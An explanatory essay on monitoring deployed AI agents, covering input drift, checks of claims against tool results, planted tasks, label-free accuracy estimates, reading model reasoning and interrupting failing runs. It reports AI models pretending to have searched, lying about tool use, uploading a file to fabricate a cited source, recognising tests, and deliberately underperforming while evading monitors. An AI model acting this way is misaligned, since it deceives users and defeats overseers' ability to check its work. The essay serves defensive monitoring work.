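A fragile success does not show up in an error log. While the cue or aid it depends on is still there, the agent's answers are right, its tools return normally and nobody complains. Checking the answers would only confirm that they are correct, and operators often can't check them anyway. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of current practice, notes that correct labels may arrive late or never, so monitoring depends heavily on indirect measures such as response times and error rates.

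*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a problem of this kind that appeared in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had run a search. Even if the arithmetic was right every time, users would wrongly believe that the answer came from a source. The researchers call this calculator hacking and say that their automated audit would have found it before release. OpenAI later added it to the deceptive behaviours it tests for.

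Calculator hacking continued in later models. A grading model found it in 11 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies from GPT-5.2 and 35 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. A broader category, lying about tools, rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, or about one reply in 480. These rates depend on the grader and exclude business customers, but both roughly tripled between the two releases, a large increase that would not have appeared in an error log.

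An operator can also watch for a change in the inputs, claims that no tool result supports, disagreement between runs or models, and failure on planted tasks that lack one thing the agent may rely on.

### Changes in the inputs

To measure drift, an operator first needs a record of the inputs on which the agent was tested. Software converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar requests. It then compares this week's share of each group, $p_i$, with the share in the test set, $q_i$. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

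$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If 80% of the test requests were about bookings and 20% about refunds, and this week's requests are split evenly, $D$ is about 0.22. It would be zero if the split had not changed.

The operator must then decide how large a change should raise an alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection, the problem of detecting a change quickly without too many false alarms. One classic method adds up small excesses. If $D$ is normally below 0.05, ten days at 0.08 add up to an excess of 0.30, which can trigger an alarm even though no single day looked unusual. The same paper points out that the model, the document search and the tools can also drift, so the operator has to watch them as well as the requests.

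*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that detects changes in users' requests by tracking structured descriptions of them, on a service with hundreds of millions of users. The paper lists linking these descriptions to quality measurements as future work, so a drift alarm means that the requests have changed, but the answers may still be fine.

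The opposite error is more dangerous. If an airline changes its baggage allowance, passengers will ask the same questions in the same words, but the old answers will be wrong. This is concept drift, a change in the relation between the input and the right answer. Only two of the sources in the monitoring review tracked it. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) discusses the related problem of shifts in variables that the model can't capture from the text.

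### Claims without a matching tool result

The trace gives more direct evidence. Cao and colleagues compared customer-service agents' claims with the agents' records after the runs had ended, but software can do this before the customer sees the answer. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) flags a run if the log contains no tool output and the final answer asserts a result or action that would have needed a tool. Refusals and statements of intent don't count. This rule would catch the airline chatbot that claimed to have looked up a fare.

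A check that only confirms that a tool returned something would miss calculator hacking, because the browser did return a result. A stricter check must test whether the agent made the right kind of call and whether the values in its answer match what the call returned. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) recommends tracing every price, date and measurement in an answer back to a retrieval, and watching for data that an agent invents after a tool call fails.

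*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tests a verifier called Sauron that also compares the agent's actions with the final state of the system. Sauron flagged 97% of runs with planted faults and 2% of clean runs, a difference of 95 points. Two other verifiers that received the full trace had differences of 67 and 71 points. When the agent's claims contradicted the final state, both flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. A fluent trace can apparently mislead a verifier that doesn't check what changed in the system.

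Even those rates produce many false alarms when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs contain one. Sauron would flag 97 of the 100 faulty runs and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about a third of its flags would be correct. Simpler detectors have the same problem. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) scanned responses for phrases claiming that a computation had run. The scan flagged 26 responses, and experts confirmed 10 as fabricated. The detector may also misread the trace. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) gives the example of a correct answer that the software fails to extract.

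A claim can also match a tool result that is misleading. Suppose a search tool reads only the first 100 of 5,000 bookings and returns "no bookings found". The agent repeats this, and the verifier finds that the claim matches the result. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) therefore proposes auditing the code that turns each tool's result into text, to find places where the text implies that the tool did more than it really did.

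An agent might create the evidence it cites. *AI agents learn from 'the best'* (Coutinho, 2026) relays an Associated Press report on an incident that OpenAI disclosed. An agent had calculated an answer and needed an online source for it, so it uploaded a file to the public internet. A matching program would find the link and the file, and would accept the citation unless it also checked that the source existed before the run.

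### Disagreement between runs and models

An operator can measure disagreement between runs by giving the agent the same task several times and finding the share of runs whose answer differs from the most common one. If seven of ten runs give the same answer, disagreement is 30%. Like Pass^k, this measure detects answers that depend on chance but misses a shortcut that the agent takes every time.

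Comparing two models that rely on different things is more informative. In the two-hospital example, the model that follows the cue and the model that follows the sign disagree on 185 of 1,000 cases at the first hospital but on 500 at the second. This increase is visible without knowing the patients' diagnoses. A drift monitor that tracked the cue and the sign separately could miss the change, because each might be as common as before and only how often they occur together would differ.

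### Planted tasks with one support removed

The most direct test is to plant tasks with known answers among the real ones. Each task has two versions, one complete and one without something the agent may be relying on, such as the machine's mark on an X-ray. An agent that passes 95% of the complete versions and 60% of the others depends on what was removed for roughly a third of the tasks. For the airline chatbot, the operator could disable the fare lookup. The chatbot should then say that it can't check. If it gives a specific allowance, it is guessing, even if the allowance is correct.

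A few such tasks are enough to find a common weakness. If removing the support causes failure one time in five, ten tasks have an 89% chance of exposing at least one failure. But the operator first has to suspect that the agent relies on the support, as with the hospital models.

The planted tasks must also look real, in case the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the runs from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of real conversations in which a model had written a new reply to the last message. Real requests with one detail changed therefore make better planted tasks than invented requests.

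The agent also needs tools that behave normally but can't send a real refund. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools for coding agents. When that model could work from the original run, the code and other records, another model could no longer tell the simulated runs from real ones. A less faithful simulation can hide the problem. For GPT-5.4, their replays predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

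### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods turn these signals into an estimate of accuracy. In one, developers adjust the model's confidence scores on labelled cases so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They then average the scores on new cases to estimate accuracy there.

Another method reweights old results to estimate accuracy on a different mix of requests. Suppose an agent correctly answers 95% of simple requests and 60% of complex ones. When 80% of requests are simple, its overall accuracy is 88%. If only half are simple, the estimate falls to 77.5%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) states the usual assumption behind such estimates, that the inputs may change but the relation between an input and its right answer stays the same.

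Agreement between models gives a third estimate. If two models answer yes-or-no questions with the same accuracy $a$ and make independent errors, they agree on a share

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

of the questions. Agreement of 82% therefore implies an accuracy of 90%, assuming that both do better than chance.

All three can fail badly on a model that relies on a shortcut. Here is what they would give for the cue-following hospital model at the second hospital, where its true accuracy is 50%:

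| Method | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average confidence, adjusted at the first hospital | 95% |
| Reweighting by the cue | 95% |
| Reweighting by the cue and the sign together | 88% |
| Agreement with another model that follows the same cue | 100% |
| Agreement with the sign-follower, if that model is still 85% accurate | 50% |

The third row detects the change in the inputs but still relies on the cue being as trustworthy as it was before the change. The last row is right only because it relies on the other model being unchanged, which the operator can't confirm without labels. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the same two failures: after a shift, confidence may stop tracking accuracy, and agreement can rise while the models are consistently wrong.

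Results for language models are better when the shift is mild. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from agreement between answers. When the test problems were in different languages from the calibration problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own word probabilities, but the shift removes the method's statistical guarantee.

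*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) uses how widely a model's internal representations spread out as a signal of accuracy. In one test of an 8-billion-parameter model, the spread fell from 0.089 on questions the model got right to 0.081 on sets where it got half wrong. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it fell only from 0.194 to 0.192, about the size of the measurement error, so the signal isn't reliable for every model.

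Many companies have a second language model grade the agent's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why the method of correcting for the grader's mistakes matters when the agent's accuracy changes. Suppose the grader passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the agent was 80% accurate when the company tested the grader. At that point, 95% of passed answers and 33% of rejected ones were right. If the agent's accuracy later falls to 50%, the grader will pass 55% of its answers, and applying the old 95% and 33% will give an estimate of 67%. Using the grader's pass rates for right and wrong answers instead gives the correct figure, (0.55 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 50%. This method also fails if the new wrong answers are more convincing than the old ones, because the grader will then pass more than 20% of them.

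A monitor can itself depend on the model it was calibrated on. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested one that checks an agent's steps for unusual patterns. When calibrated on one model and used on another, it did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.53) and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised its AUC to 0.89. An operator who replaces the agent's model should therefore assume that the old alarm thresholds no longer work.

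Having people label a few cases is often better than any of these estimates. A model that is 95% accurate should make about one error in 20 random cases, but somebody who checked 20 at the second hospital would find about ten. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with many from a second model. In a test where the questions suddenly became too hard for the deployed model, this method raised the alarm sooner.

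### Errors that are confident and consistent

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether shortcuts defeat detectors of this kind. The researchers invented 20,000 people with six facts each, such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small language models on texts describing half of them. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined a fact about them; otherwise the researchers chose the fact at random.

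They then asked the model for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training texts and of nonexistent people created by changing middle names. Any birthplace it gave for a nonexistent person was a fabrication. The detectors used the model's attention patterns, its uncertainty about its words, or a probe of its internal activations.

Some detectors worked well when $\rho$ was 0, but most of these failed when it was 0.9. The model confidently gave nonexistent people the birthplace that matched their surname. In a related experiment, the researchers linked facts to the wording of questions. A detector based on the probability the model assigned to its own answer had an AUC near 1.0 without the link, but its AUC fell sharply as the link grew stronger. Training models to say "I don't know" also worked less well as $\rho$ rose, and larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better than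 smaller ones.

The model's confidence was reasonable given the training data, because at $\rho = 0.9$ guessing from the surname would be right for at least nine in ten real people. Like the cue-following hospital model, the language model had learned a rule that worked nearly everywhere it had been tested, and no one could tell from its confidence where the rule would stop working. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models, that those that learn the correlation well enough to generalise will also be confident about cases they have never seen.

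They also looked for the effect in existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, using factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They ran each question ten times and measured the overlap between its subject and the model's answer, meaning how often Wikipedia articles mention the two together. Models were more confident and more consistent when the overlap was high. One model, asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, named the Association for Computing Machinery. The right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but "computer scientist" overlaps about eight times as much with the wrong answer. In two open models, most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with the highest overlap.

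This second part is weaker evidence because nobody can vary the correlations inside GPT-5 the way the researchers varied the surnames, and questions with high overlap may differ in other ways. The detectors that failed look only at the model. Checking claims against tool results would still flag a birthplace that no record supports.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not reveal a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that such text often leaves out what produced the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its internal activations showed that it partly used a remembered pattern for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

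In another test, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Barez and colleagues mention a criticism that such tests overstate the problem. Even so, if a model's reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, an operator can't treat that as evidence that the model didn't use one.

Newer models' reasoning may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes the system card as reporting a decrease in monitorability on OpenAI's standard tests, which include conditions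 where the model isn't pushed to evade monitors. The Stack quotes the model card as calling the decrease "substantial".

These tests concern misbehaviour, not shortcuts. A model's reasoning text may leave out an accidental correlation even when there is no reason to hide it, because nothing requires the text to mention it.

Reading an agent's written reasoning still helps, because an admission is useful even if the absence of one isn't. OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2 remembered a coding fix by reading its reasoning. A phrase such as "I will assume" before a price is equally informative. Barez and colleagues recommend keeping written reasoning for monitoring, provided that people verify it in other ways. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use in its external deployment and describes this as an additional layer of protection.

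It is unclear how much reading a model's reasoning helps. Williams and colleagues used public conversations to predict how often models would mislead users in ChatGPT. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Predicting a failure and preventing it

Suppose a monitor does predict failures well. It seems natural to interrupt the agent and tell it to try again, but this can also ruin runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in the success rate as

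$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that fail without interruption, $r$ is the share of those that interruption rescues, and $d$ is the share of successful runs that it spoils. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, rescuing 30% of failures and spoiling 10% of successes gives

$$0.2 \times 0.3 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = -0.02,$$

a loss of two percentage points. Interruption helps only if $p$ is greater than $d/(r+d)$, which here is 25%.

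Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether the agent would fail. It had an AUC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The table shows success rates on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

| Success rate (%) | No interruption | Last action undone | Warning added |
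|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 points on HotPotQA when the software undid its actions. Nearly all of the loss came from interruptions in the first steps, when the agent was already about to succeed. Once interrupted, it often abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search. Qwen-3-8B scored 51% when a trained predictor chose when to interrupt it and 49% when it was interrupted at random just as often, so most of the harm came from the interruption itself.

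The researchers recommend trying interruption on about 50 tasks first. In a pilot on ALFWorld with Qwen-3-8B, 89% of runs failed. Interruption rescued 12% of the failed runs and spoiled 56% of the successful ones. At those rates, interruption should help if more than 82% of runs fail, as they did here, and in the full test it added up to 2.8 points. But the 56% is based on very few runs, because the agent seldom succeeded.

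Better prediction of failures would not have changed much, since interrupting only the HotPotQA runs that were going to fail would have added 4 to 8 points. Running every task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. Running a task twice is safer when both attempts can use a copy of the database, because an agent can't cancel a real booking twice and then choose between the results.

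The predictor was trained on runs labelled by their final outcome, so a lucky success counted as a success. A monitor trained this way can learn which runs will fail the current test, but its training data doesn't mark which passing runs would fail later.

### What to do when a signal fires

Stopping a run or handing it to a person avoids the risk that the agent abandons a good answer. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests and gets 800 right, and a monitor flags half of the failures and 10% of the successes. A person then takes over 180 requests, 80 of them unnecessarily. If that person gets all 180 right, the failures that reach customers fall from 200 to 100. This takes staff time, so the number of people available limits how sensitive the monitor can be.

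The right response depends on the signal. An unsupported claim concerns one answer, so the software can hold that answer back and ask a person to check it. The person needs to see the tool results as well as the agent's summary, because the summary can be wrong, as GPT-5's was about the supposed Gold member.

Drift usually affects one kind of request. If refund requests start to differ from those in the test, the operator can stop the agent from issuing refunds and let it keep answering questions about luggage. If the agent fails planted tasks when a particular support is missing, the operator should withdraw its permission for tasks that depend on that support, even if its recent answers have all been correct. If the operator can't tell which tasks those are, stopping the agent entirely is safer.

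OpenAI paused internal deployment of a long-running model after a series of incidents. It turned the failures into new tests and began to monitor whole runs, because actions that are each acceptable can together lead to a bad outcome. OpenAI reports that improving the model on those tests also made it safer in use. An operator who has narrowed an agent's tasks can decide when to restore them in the same way, by testing the agent on the cases that triggered the alarm and on new cases that lack the same support.
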